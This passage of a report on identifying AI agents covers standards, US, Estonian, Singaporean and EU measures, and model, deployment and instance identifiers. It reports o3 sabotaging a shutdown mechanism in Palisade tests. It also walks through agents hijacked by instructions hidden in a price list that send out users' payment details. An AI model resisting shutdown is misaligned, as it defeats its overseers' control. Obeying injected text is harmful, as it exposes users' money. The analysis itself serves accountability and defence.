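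The foundation also has a specification, AuthZEN, for checking permissions. When an agent tries to open a file, the file system sends a standard request to a separate server that holds the company's rules, and the server returns a yes or no. The company could then change a rule once, without editing every program the agent uses.

### Drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's basic protocols, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft doesn't necessarily have its support. As of mid-2026, no body had ratified a single standard for agent identity, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026). Several IETF specifications cover parts of the problem, but only some are finished.

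| Specification | Problem | How it works | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Ordinary OAuth permissions, such as "payments", are too broad | The agent requests a specific permission, such as 110 euros to one airline, and the token records it | Finished |
| DPoP | A thief can use a stolen token | The server ties the token to a secret key, and the agent signs each request with that key | Finished |
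| WIMSE | Programs on different systems have no common way to recognise each other | Each program has a credential and proves that it holds the matching key | Draft |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Employees have to approve each connection between workplace programs | The employer's login system vouches for the employee, and the agent exchanges this statement for a token | Draft |
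| Transaction Tokens | A service late in a chain can't see who started the request | A signed token records who started it and why, and travels along the chain | Draft |
| Web Bot Auth | Any bot can claim to be another | The bot signs its requests with its operator's key | Draft |

Only Web Bot Auth was designed for bots. The others also apply to ordinary software, which is an advantage because companies can adopt them without first deciding what counts as an agent.

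Transaction Tokens address a weakness that South and others found in delegation. For example, when an insurance employee tells an agent to settle a claim for 900 euros, the agent contacts the claims system, which contacts the payment system. The payment system may receive only a request from the claims system, but a transaction token lets it check which employee started the request and for what amount, so it can refuse if a hijacked agent has changed the 900 euros to 9,000.

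But this works only among services that trust the same issuer. If the insurer's agent asks a garage's agent to arrange a repair, and the garage's agent orders parts from a third company, that company may not recognize the token. The draft therefore leaves Srinivasan's example of three companies' agents passing work along a chain mostly unsolved.

### Signed requests from bots

Web Bot Auth is the IETF work most relevant to websites, because it concerns agents that the website's owner has never met. It replaces the user-agent string, in which a bot can call itself Chrome, with a signature that others can't forge:

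1. The company that operates the bot publishes a public key on its own website.
2. The bot signs each request with the matching secret key and says where to find the public one.
3. The website that receives the request fetches the public key and checks the signature.

If Perplexity's shopping agent had signed its requests, Amazon could have recognised it by its signature. But an unsigned agent can still identify itself as Chrome, and a missing signature doesn't prove that a visitor is an agent.

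*Agent Identity*, a personal online guide by shuji-bonji, groups Web Bot Auth with schemes that give each running agent a globally unique identifier, which would make it similar to the ID that Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed. Tech Policy Press instead describes it as showing which company operates a bot, and the three steps above support that reading. A company could give every agent its own key, but those steps don't require it. If a company used one key for all its agents, a forum could complain to the company about a particular request but couldn't tell whether the same agent had come back.

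The guide also notes that one agent often needs more than one kind of identity. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, acts on the user's behalf when the user asks for an edit. The guide compares it to a service account, an account that companies give to software, when it hands work to sub-agents on its own initiative.

### Proving permission but not intention

These specifications can show quite reliably that a user gave an agent permission, at least within one company. They do much less to show what the user wanted, so they would still let the Sunday ticket through.

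The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops passkeys (a replacement for passwords), is looking at agent credentials tied to the user's identity. Fisher and Galluzzo said in August that this work was at an early stage. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, objects that a passkey can't show whether a human or the agent approved an action. Biometric Update reports that iProov has released open-source software called HAPS, which checks for a live face before an important action.

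A live face would be harder for an agent to supply than a password. But Forrest says some people now have more than a hundred agents working for them. If a hundred agents each asked for a face scan ten times a day, their user would have to complete 1,000 scans daily. The method seems suitable for a large bank transfer but not for most of what agents do.

### Registers, incident records and government

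Fisher and Galluzzo mention software companies that are building "agentic identity registries", which are private lists that help a business keep track of its agents. Customers and courts can't consult them directly. None of the specifications above calls for a public body to keep a list of agents or to check the legal name of whoever runs one. Standards bodies have no power to compel registration, and most of the companies that take part want to deploy agents safely themselves, so a public register would do little to help them.

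NIST has addressed incidents in separate guidance. On 16 October 2026, it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker directed them.

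The definition suits a laboratory checking whether its own model misbehaved, but it would be too narrow for the database of past incidents that Chan, Kolt and colleagues wanted to attach to an agent's ID. A shop deciding whether to accept an agent wants to know whether hidden text has fooled similar agents many times, regardless of who was to blame.

The practices include channels for outsiders to report problems, but outsiders can use them only if they know whose agent caused the trouble. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

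According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop in May 2026, and the workshop report recommends common formats for describing incidents, better control of the credentials that agents use, and ways to trace work across several agents. So far these are only participants' recommendations, but if NIST adopted all of them, an incident report could include the identifier of the agent involved, and other companies could search for it.

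None of this gives a victim a legal right to learn who was behind an agent. At the same conference where Galluzzo described the comments, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, welcomed the industry's work on evidence of what agents do, but said trust would need regulation in the long term. She pointed out that people's current protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules.

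## How legislators and governments have responded

The regulation that Rinearson called for exists mostly in draft. Members of the US Congress have introduced several bills on identifying agents, but none had become law by late 2026. Estonia's government has drafted a bill, Singapore has published voluntary guidance, and the European Union has a general law on AI that doesn't single out agents.

| Measure | What it would identify or put on record | Legal force |
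|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Companies and people that provide agents | Bill, before a Senate committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Agents inside an organisation's own systems | Bill, introduced in the House |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (US) | AI web crawlers, to the websites they visit | Bill, introduced in the House |
| Estonia's plan | Agents, by a code | Draft bill |
| Singapore's framework | Agents inside a company | Voluntary |
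| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems and their providers | Law, but the high-risk duties have yet to take effect |

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

On 29 June 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer). The bill is mainly about access. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), Warner's office warns that dominant platforms could restrict competing agents or steer users towards their own products. In 2019, Warner introduced a bill to let people hand their social media settings to a service of their choice. The new draft extends that idea to agents that shop, post and manage money.

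Warner asked for comments and introduced the bill three weeks later, on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's official record lists it as S. 5051, with Warner as its only sponsor, and shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It is still pending there, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The bill calls an agent a "custodial user agent". This means software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so a simple script that checks prices might qualify. Because the definition requires authorisation, the bill's duties for these agents wouldn't apply to an agent that nobody had authorised.

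A large online platform is a product or service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. It could be a shop, a social network, a personal finance service or an AI service. Suppose a customer of such a shop wants an independent agent to buy her household goods:

1. The company that provides the agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may allow it to register by attesting that it follows the rules.
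2. The customer authorises the agent to buy household goods.
3. The agent requests access through an interface that the shop has to maintain for outside agents. FTC procedures let the shop verify that the request comes on behalf of the customer.
4. The shop deals with the agent on the same terms as with the customer herself.
5. The agent records its actions as it goes, and the customer can ask to see the records.
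6. If the customer withdraws her permission, the shop hears of it promptly and may shut the agent out.

The FTC or an approved certification body has 180 days to evaluate a registration. The draft does not seem to require the provider to wait for the result, so an agent could trade for months before anyone had checked its provider's claims.

### Who would register

Descriptions of the register differ on whether it would list agents or their providers. Warner's office describes a registry of trusted AI agents, both in its June announcement and in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), which presented the introduced bill. The office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says in one place that only agents registered with the FTC could use the platforms, and in another that providers would register. The news site CyberScoop describes a list of providers.

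Under section 3(d) of the draft text, a "custodial user agent provider" must register before any agent that it operates or offers can use a platform's interface. Davis Wright Tremaine also describes the introduced bill as requiring providers to register. The bill therefore registers the provider and requires no separate entry for a product or a running agent.

A user who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider, so the number of registrations depends on how people get their agents. A company whose shopping agent has 2 million users would register once, but 2 million people who ran the same open-source agent at home would each have to register. The FTC would then need to evaluate each of them within 180 days. That is unlikely to work unless the evaluation of home users is close to automatic, and such an evaluation would reveal little about them.

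A platform that caught an agent misbehaving would know which provider to contact, but it would need more specific information to find out which of the provider's 2 million agents was responsible. The draft has NIST identify or write standards for verifying an agent's "identity and registration status", so it distinguishes identity from registration. A standard could give every running agent its own identifier, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose, but the draft doesn't require this. It also leaves the FTC to decide what a registration contains.

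### Access in return for registration

Like Werbach's scheme, the bill rewards registration, but with access to platforms instead of limited liability. A large platform may turn away any agent whose provider hasn't registered, so a provider that wants its agent to shop there has a strong reason to register, while one that never deals with a large platform has none.

In return, the platform loses much of its freedom to refuse registered agents. It must offer access on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms and give competing agents an interface equivalent to the one its own agent uses. It may charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. As the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), a platform that changed its interface to keep authorised agents out would also violate the Act.

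This addresses the danger that services will accept IDs from only a few large deployers. A home user with an unusual agent would have a legal right to use it on the largest platforms if she registered with a federal agency, but she would have no such right on smaller sites.

A platform could still refuse an agent on security grounds. It would have to report the reason for each refusal and file its security standards with the FTC, which would publish them. The provider would get time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days, in brackets) and could appeal to the FTC. The refusal reports would also be public, without personal or commercially sensitive information. These reports are the part of the bill closest to the shared incident records that researchers want, although they would not cover incidents on smaller sites. Other shops could read them to learn why a platform had refused an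 agent.

The bill might not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. It is written on the assumption that agents will use a separate access channel. Perplexity would get such a channel at Amazon, but the bill leaves open what happens if an agent keeps using the ordinary checkout page.

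The FTC could hand much of the checking to independent certification bodies. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties unless the FTC or an opponent rebutted the presumption. To keep certifiers independent, the draft excludes any that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. TRUSTe's fees came from many websites, so they would not have excluded it. A certifier with 50 clients that each provide 2 per cent of its income would also pass the test, but could still lose business by being strict. The requirement to reassess agents periodically is a better safeguard, if the FTC reviews how certifiers do it.

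### A duty of loyalty

The draft gives agents duties that resemble those of a financial adviser, which is what Zittrain asked for in 2024. An agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It may use the user's data only to provide the service, so its provider couldn't sell a user's shopping history or use it for advertising. Users can't waive these duties. The FTC could fine providers for violations and would count each affected user as a separate violation.

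These duties would help the buyer in the phonograph case more than any identifier would, because the buyer's agent paid 50 dollars too much under a deal between its company and the seller. Under the section-by-section summary, providers could earn money from affiliate links only if the agent doesn't put the consumer's interests second. The draft itself is less clear. It prohibits acts that benefit "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense, but the commission benefits the company, so a court would have to decide whether the rule covers it.

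Agents would also need the user's express permission to pass her authority to someone else's agent, and the second agent would owe her the same duties. This resembles the rule in delegation credentials that authority never expands as it is passed along. The wording is unclear on whether an agent needs permission to start a sub-agent run by the same provider.

The duty to keep records is weaker than it looks because the records exist for the user, who can have the agent delete them. This protects honest users' privacy, but it would also help scammers, whose victims and investigators need the logs most. Chan, Ezell and colleagues wanted logs partly for such investigators.

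### Goodman's objection

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, welcomes the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet comply with it. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) writes that compliance would require agents to have legally recognised duties to consumers and to understand what a particular consumer wants. Consumers would also have to be able to understand what their agents do, all without compromising privacy or security. She reads Warner's decision to publish a discussion draft first as a tacit admission that these conditions don't exist.

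Her main example is auditing. Proving that an agent had secretly worked for the platform would require a reliable record of what it did and why, but no current method reliably explains why. An agent that misjudges its user's taste may buy the same thing as one that favours its maker's products. When several agents interact, it may also be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them.

The objection is strongest against the duty of loyalty and weaker against the rest. The draft requires records of the agent's actions, not its reasons, and deployers can already log actions. OAuth tokens can already limit and revoke permission, at least where an agent deals directly with one service. Registering a company needs no new technology. Dropping only the loyalty rules would remove most of the technical problem Goodman raises, but it would also remove the bill's main protection for consumers.

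Goodman doesn't consider the missing technology fatal, since legal requirements can push companies to develop it if the institutions are capable enough. She worries more about the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, and she thinks the registration requirement in particular may depend on a more independent FTC than now exists. An agency that decides which agents may enter the largest platforms has considerable power over the agents' providers. The right to appeal a platform's refusal doesn't help much, because appeals go to the same agency.

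Davis Wright Tremaine also finds that the draft bill doesn't determine when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent makes a mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than she expected, the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider could all argue that someone else should pay. The bill only sets up a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes.

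### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. "Our bill puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country," Gottheimer said, according to the news agency IANS.

*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill would give NIST a year from enactment to publish standards, guidelines and best practices on how organisations can deploy agents securely. Gottheimer compared the bill to driving licences, number plates and car insurance, but the published descriptions include no requirement to get a licence before launching an agent and no office to issue one. They don't mention insurance either.

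The standards would cover four tasks, according to the press release *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) from Gottheimer's office:

- finding every agent in an organisation's systems and keeping a continuous inventory
- verifying who built and operates each agent without relying on the vendor's word
- monitoring agents in real time, for example for prompt injection or data theft
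- allowing, denying or withdrawing an agent's access at any moment

Sabin adds tamper-proof logs. Together, these measures resemble the identifiers, monitoring and logs in *Visibility into AI Agents*, except that only the organisation would see the results. Suppose a hospital finds 40 agents on its network, nine of which its IT department hadn't approved. It could trace those nine to the employees or vendors who brought them in and block any it didn't trust. Patients and regulators would learn what it found only if the hospital told them.

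Most of this would be voluntary. According to Sabin, the bill would press companies that bid for new federal contracts to meet the standards. Gottheimer's office goes further, saying the bill requires federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, a federal agency, would have to act, but a private hospital with no federal contract could ignore the standards.

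The bill might still have some effect through purchasing, because a company that adapts its agents for federal customers may sell the same version to everyone else. Otherwise it would mainly add a deadline and a group of organisations that have to comply, since the ten principles that NIST published in October already address many of the same issues. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy, Infoblox and Palo Alto Networks, which sell internet addresses, network management and security software, and probably expect to sell tools for meeting the standards.

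### Other bills in Congress

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act comes closer to requiring identification. Representatives Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it in the House. According to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*, it would require AI-powered stealth web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit. Web Bot Auth could provide a way to do this. Unlike the Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill would impose a duty on private operators. But it concerns crawlers, which collect web pages, and would require less information about them than Hadfield wants about agents that sign contracts.

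Two other bills would serve the researchers' aims without identifying agents. The Secure AI Development Act, which Warner introduced alongside the AI AGENT Act, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on the one that airlines and pilots use. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Hadfield's off-switch would instead stop one agent at a time by cancelling its registration.

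All these bills look unlikely to pass. Sabin writes that other AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress, and that US officials urged the G20 countries in September to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

### Estonia's codes for agents

Estonia's plan is closer to Hadfield's original proposal than any of the American bills are. The government has drafted a bill for a central database of agent codes, according to ERR News, the public broadcaster's English-language service. Unlike Warner's, which would list providers, the database would list agents.

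The country is a natural place to try this, because every resident already has a personal identification code and an identity card with secret keys stored on its chip. The code identifies a person, and the card proves that identity when the person logs in to a bank or signs a contract online. Ansper's objection that a register achieves nothing without strong authentication follows from this arrangement. An agent with only a code would be like a person who gives an identification number but has no card, which anyone who had seen the number could do.

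Giving agents the equivalent of an identity card would be harder than giving cards to people. A person can usually tell when a card has gone missing, but someone can copy an agent's key without the owner noticing. Estonia would also need something like a delegation credential to show a bank what an agent may do.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. This non-binding guidance advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what an agent can access before deployment, keep named people accountable, test and monitor agents, and explain to users what the agents can do.

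The framework recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department that answers for it. It also recommends that organisations record when someone delegates authority to an agent, and prevent people from giving an agent more permissions than they have themselves. For example, a payroll clerk who can read salaries but not change them couldn't give an agent permission to change them.

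South and NIST give the same advice, and it also does little to help a customer or website that can't see the company's records.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of agents

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so agents fall under it, but its duties depend on what a system is for. It treats recruitment as a high-risk use. For the hiring agent that Chan, Ezell and colleagues imagine, this brings several duties that resemble the researchers' proposals:

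- The system must automatically log events, and its provider and deployer must keep the logs for at least six months.
- The provider must enter itself and the system in an EU database before selling it.
- The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities.

The database lists products, so a hiring agent used by 300 employers would have one entry. Private employers wouldn't have to register their use of it. A regulator who suspected bias across many firms could find the product and its provider in the database, but would have to ask the provider which firms had bought it. This gives regulators part of the overall view the researchers wanted, but only for uses on the high-risk list.

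The shopping agent in the Lisbon example would probably not be high-risk. Providers of systems that deal directly with people must ensure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that calls a hotel would therefore have to identify itself as an AI to the receptionist. It wouldn't have to do so when using the hotel's website, since a website isn't a person, and it wouldn't have to disclose who sent it in either case.

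A new duty to identify agents would fit awkwardly into this structure, because the Act attaches duties to a system when a company puts it on the market, while an agent's identifier matters most when the agent acts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt similarly consider the Act's oversight too intermittent for agents.

### Whether officials drew on the research

Neither the American press releases nor Warner's section-by-section summary mentions the research on agent identifiers. The summary justifies registration as a way to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful tools, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app through which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained people's Facebook data. Gottheimer and Zittrain both use the comparison to a number plate, but it is an obvious one, and Gottheimer may have thought of it himself.

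The clearest overlap is in the standards Warner wants NIST to identify or write, which include "scope-limited and revocable delegation credentials". South and colleagues proposed much the same in 2025, so some indirect influence is plausible, but Warner's published explanations do not confirm it.

Of the researchers' three aims, officials have taken up accountability most readily, but mainly accountability to an agent's own user or the organisation that runs it. Warner would protect the customer from a disloyal agent, while Gottheimer, Lawler and Singapore's authority would help organisations control the agents in their systems. Officials have paid less attention to strangers, who were the research's starting point. If somebody's agent flooded a small film forum with spam, the forum's operator would be below Warner's threshold and would have no access to the inventories under the other two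 measures. Under the EU's Act, the forum's members should be able to tell that the posts come from an AI, but they would not know whose it was.

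## Whether to identify the model, the deployment or the instance

An identifier for an AI agent could refer to a model, a deployment or an instance, and anyone using the identifier needs to know which. A model is the trained system, mainly its weights. A deployment is a model as one company has set it up, with that company's instructions, tools and software. An instance is one running copy of a deployment. If a bank and a games company build assistants on the same model, there is one model and two deployments, and each conversation is a separate instance.

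| Level | What shares an identifier | Proposals at this level | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything that runs on the same weights | The registry of advanced models that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023 | Showing the government what companies are building |
| Deployment | All copies of one company's product | The EU AI Act's database; Google's Agent Card | Finding the company behind a product; describing a service to callers |
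| Instance | One running copy | Chan, Kolt and colleagues; Shavit and colleagues; Zittrain | Tracing an incident and stopping the agent that caused it |

Senator Warner's bill would identify the company that provides an agent, which is broader than identifying the model, deployment or instance. Hadfield leaves open whether each copy of an agent needs its own entry, so her register could identify either deployments or instances.

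Each level suits different information. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that information about a whole system should be true regardless of what its users have typed into it. Test results can therefore be attached to the system, but a record that one user's agent read a malicious page an hour ago belongs to the instance.

### Why AIs are hard to count

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib tell a story set in 2030 in which a householder lets Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on GPT-7. Cheap Qwen agents examine nearby routers and exchange data with MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, while the household's Alexa coordinates with the others. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the house has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The records show that an AI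 identifying itself as a particular build of Claude authorised one of the routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running that Claude.

It is unclear how many agents took part. The 18 Claudes might be one agent, since they started out identical, or 18, since each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 modules came from a different company, but they may have worked so closely with the Claudes that they belong to the same agent.

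With people, bodies settle such questions. An AI agent has no body, and one conversation can run on chips in several data centres. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib list further difficulties:

- Copies can work together as a swarm, and so can models from different companies.
- An agent can change piece by piece, as it receives new weights, new instructions and new memories, until nothing of the original is left.
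- Some agents last for seconds and others for years, so a rule that fits one kind may not fit the other.
- A copy may include only the weights, the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far. When two copies diverge, neither is obviously the original.
- Nobody can read an agent's goals from its weights. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

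One proposal is to count agents by looking for sets of beliefs and desires that work together to produce actions, an approach its proponents trace to John Locke's theory of personal identity. It doesn't require the agents to be conscious, only to behave as though they were pursuing goals. The last difficulty on the list makes the method hard to apply.

### What liability requires

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of AI identity that the law might need. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to the human responsible, so that a victim knows whom to sue. "Thick" identity divides AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. They want both, because even a careful user may be unable to foresee or prevent what an agent does.

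They explain thick identity with the example of twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and transfer her money to Betty before a court can seize it. The law should treat the indifferent twins as two people and the allied twins as one. Similarly, if the 18 Claudes share a goal, penalizing one leaves the other 17 to pursue it. If each cares only about its own task, punishing one for what another did deters none of them.

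The article cites a little evidence on how AIs treat their copies. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and his co-authors infer that some models extend concern to their copies. Changes in wording are weak evidence for this, since a sentence about never running again may simply prompt the model to imitate stories about machines that fear death.

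The question already affects company policy. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models may try to avoid being shut down. The article points out that the promise will discourage this only if the agent wants to preserve its weights. An agent whose goals belong to one conversation would gain nothing from a stored copy of them.

On CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib claim that the law must determine which agent caused a harm before it can decide who pays. This seems too strong where only people and companies can be liable. Air Canada's customer didn't need to know which copy of the chatbot had answered him. In the story of the home network, investigators need to trace the unclaimed Claude to whoever was running it, and an instance ID could help them do so without settling whether the other Claudes were one agent or 17. The law has to count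 agents only if it penalises the AIs themselves. Even then, the remedy Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose, a company run by AIs, avoids the count by making the company liable for whatever AIs do with its key.

### Rules for copied and altered agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues work out what a deployer should do when someone copies or changes an instance.

| What happens | Suggested rule | Reason |
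|---|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved session | Keep the old ID | Earlier incidents and context still help to explain its behaviour |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | Give each branch its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor | What happens in one branch no longer affects the other |
| Software combines several instances into a new one | Give the combination a new ID, with links to its parts | The parts can go on running separately |
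| A customer fine-tunes a system, training it further on new data | Change the part of the identifier that all instances of the system share, and link it to the original's | Fine-tuning can change behaviour |

These rules are tentative. The researchers would also accept a new ID for a reopened session if it linked to the old one. They note that other ways of defining an instance work equally well for an ID's purposes once IDs link to their ancestors. Someone dealing with a branch can follow the link to find incidents involving its ancestor, whether or not the deployer counts the two as one instance.

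An incident in one branch can also be evidence about another. If an agent accepts a fake invoice in a regenerated conversation, the agent in the sister branch might accept it too. One agent's weakness may also matter to everyone when agents are combined. If two users let their agents debate a purchase and return a joint recommendation, anyone relying on it would want to know that one of the agents was easy to fool. Users may not want all of this information passed on, and customers who fine-tune a system may expect their training data to stay private. Chan and colleagues leave open how much of an ancestor's record an ID should reveal.

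Two of the rules conflict if a user reopens a saved session after the deployer has moved to a new model. The session should keep its ID, but the change of model should change the system's part of the identifier. The simplest solution would be to keep the instance's part, change the system's part and link the new ID to the old one.

Deciding how to count copies is also partly a choice of market rules. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes three ways to treat a copy of an agent that is good at planning. It could be a new supplier, which takes on its own tasks and earns its own fees. It could be a skill that the original's owner licenses, in which case a temporary worker without an account does each job and then disappears. Or it could be a successor in a family of copies that share each duty, so that one copy's work fulfils the duty for all of them and only that copy is paid. The copying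 is technically the same in all three cases, but a customer with a complaint would pursue a different party in each.

### Sub-agents at other companies

A sub-agent that runs with another company gets its ID from that company, so the ID itself doesn't connect it to its parent. That takes a separate link, which the parent's deployer would have to sign. Otherwise, an attacker could name somebody else's agent as the parent and lead investigators to an innocent user.

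One conversation can also have two IDs. Suppose a travel firm offers customers an assistant built on a model that another company runs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that the travel firm link its own ID to that company's ID, or include the same information. A hotel with a complaint about a booking needs to contact the travel firm, which knows the customer, while a researcher who finds a flaw in the model needs to contact the company that runs it.

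### Changes of model during a task

Some AI services switch between a standard model and a slower reasoning model within one conversation. If the system's part of the identifier changed with each switch, a factory could receive an order for 2,000 kettles under one identifier and the payment details under another.

Philosophers have asked a similar question about what a person is talking to when using a chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a conversation thread held together by its memory over the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the agent can survive a change of model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) instead argues that each model in the conversation is a separate individual. The second view may be right about minds, but the factory wants to know that it is still dealing with the same order, so the identifier it relies on should follow the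 thread.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, implement a similar idea in software. They define a lasting agent by its identity record, its memory and its "body" (its code, instructions and tools), and treat the model, the computer and the chat account as replaceable. Their program, Enoch, moved an agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, to another computer and to another chat service, while preserving its identity, memory and past task numbers. In a separate supervised test, the agent switched from Codex to a third system, Muse, and back during a task. All five round trips succeeded at the first attempt.

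These results show that the records survive the move but, as Zhao and Zhao acknowledge, not that the agent behaves the same afterwards. A shop that trusts an agent because it performed well for two years on one model has less reason to trust it on another. The agent could keep its identifier, but its ID should disclose the change of model.

A copy of the agent's files would present the same identifier as the original, so Zhao and Zhao give only one copy the right to act and have cooperating software reject the other. This can't stop a malicious copy that holds working passwords or keys unless the services that accept those credentials cancel them.

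*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) would include more in an agent's identity, such as its current goal, skills, tools and model. This could help a bank notice when an agent it has allowed to pay bills starts doing something else. But an identifier that changed with every new goal could not be used to recognise a returning agent. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) makes the more practical proposal of separating the lasting agent from wherever it is currently running. The goal could then be an attribute that changes while the identifier stays the same.

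### Shutting down 200 poisoned agents

Suppose one model runs as 1,000,000 instances, and 10,000 of them belong to one company's purchasing assistant. An attacker hides instructions in a public price list, and the 200 instances that read it start sending their users' payment details to the attacker. Of those 200 instances, 150 belong to the purchasing assistant and 50 to other companies' products. Shops have so far complained about 12 of the 150.

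| Target of the shutdown | Poisoned instances it stops | Healthy instances it stops | Poisoned instances it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 200 | 999,800 | 0 |
| The deployment | 150 | 9,850 | 50 |
| The 12 instances in the complaints | 12 | 0 | 188 |

Shutting down the model stops 4,999 healthy instances for every poisoned one. Shutting down the deployment stops about 66 healthy instances for every poisoned one and leaves 50 poisoned instances running elsewhere. Acting only on the complaints affects nobody else but stops only 6 per cent of the poisoned instances.

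Links between the levels allow a better response:

1. The 12 IDs share the system's part of the identifier, so the shops' complaints all reach the same company. The instance parts differ, which tells the company that 12 agents have gone wrong, and not one agent 12 times.
2. The company looks for something the 12 have in common and finds the price list in their logs.
3. It searches its other logs for the price list, finds all 150 poisoned instances and stops them.
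4. It tells the developer of the model, who warns the other companies that use it.
5. Those companies search their own logs and stop the remaining 50.

This stops all 200 without stopping any healthy instances, provided that every company keeps logs and responds. But it takes time, so if the instances are emptying bank accounts, the company might reasonably suspend all 10,000 for an hour while it searches.

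Suppose that 10 of the poisoned instances each started three sub-agents that ran on a different model at another company. These 30 sub-agents received the attacker's instructions from their parents and never read the price list. A search for instances that read the list would miss them, and shutting down the original model for all million instances would not stop them. Investigators could find them by following the links from parent to child.

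A link between copies should also record when they split. If a user regenerated an answer before the agent read the price list, the other branch may be unaffected. If the split came afterwards, both branches contain the attacker's instructions. A saved session is also dangerous, because the instructions are still in its history when the user reopens it. The rule that a reopened session keeps its ID helps, because a block on that ID would still apply.

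After the company stops the 200 instances, new ones could still read the price list. The company should therefore block the page for the whole deployment, even though it shuts down only those instances.

Many companies couldn't respond this precisely today. According to *AI Identity*, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. If all 10,000 purchasing assistants used one key, a shop that cancelled it would cut them all off.

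### Recalls, lawsuits and running processes

A recall should start from the model or the deployment. If a model's weights contain a flaw that makes it misread dosages, the developer needs to reach everyone who uses them, whatever their conversations contain. A recall that lists only the original model's identifier would miss fine-tuned versions, which have different system identifiers, unless those identifiers link back to the original. The recall also relies on companies correctly reporting which model they run. *AI Identity* notes that a model card offers no cryptographic proof that a deployed model is the one it describes.

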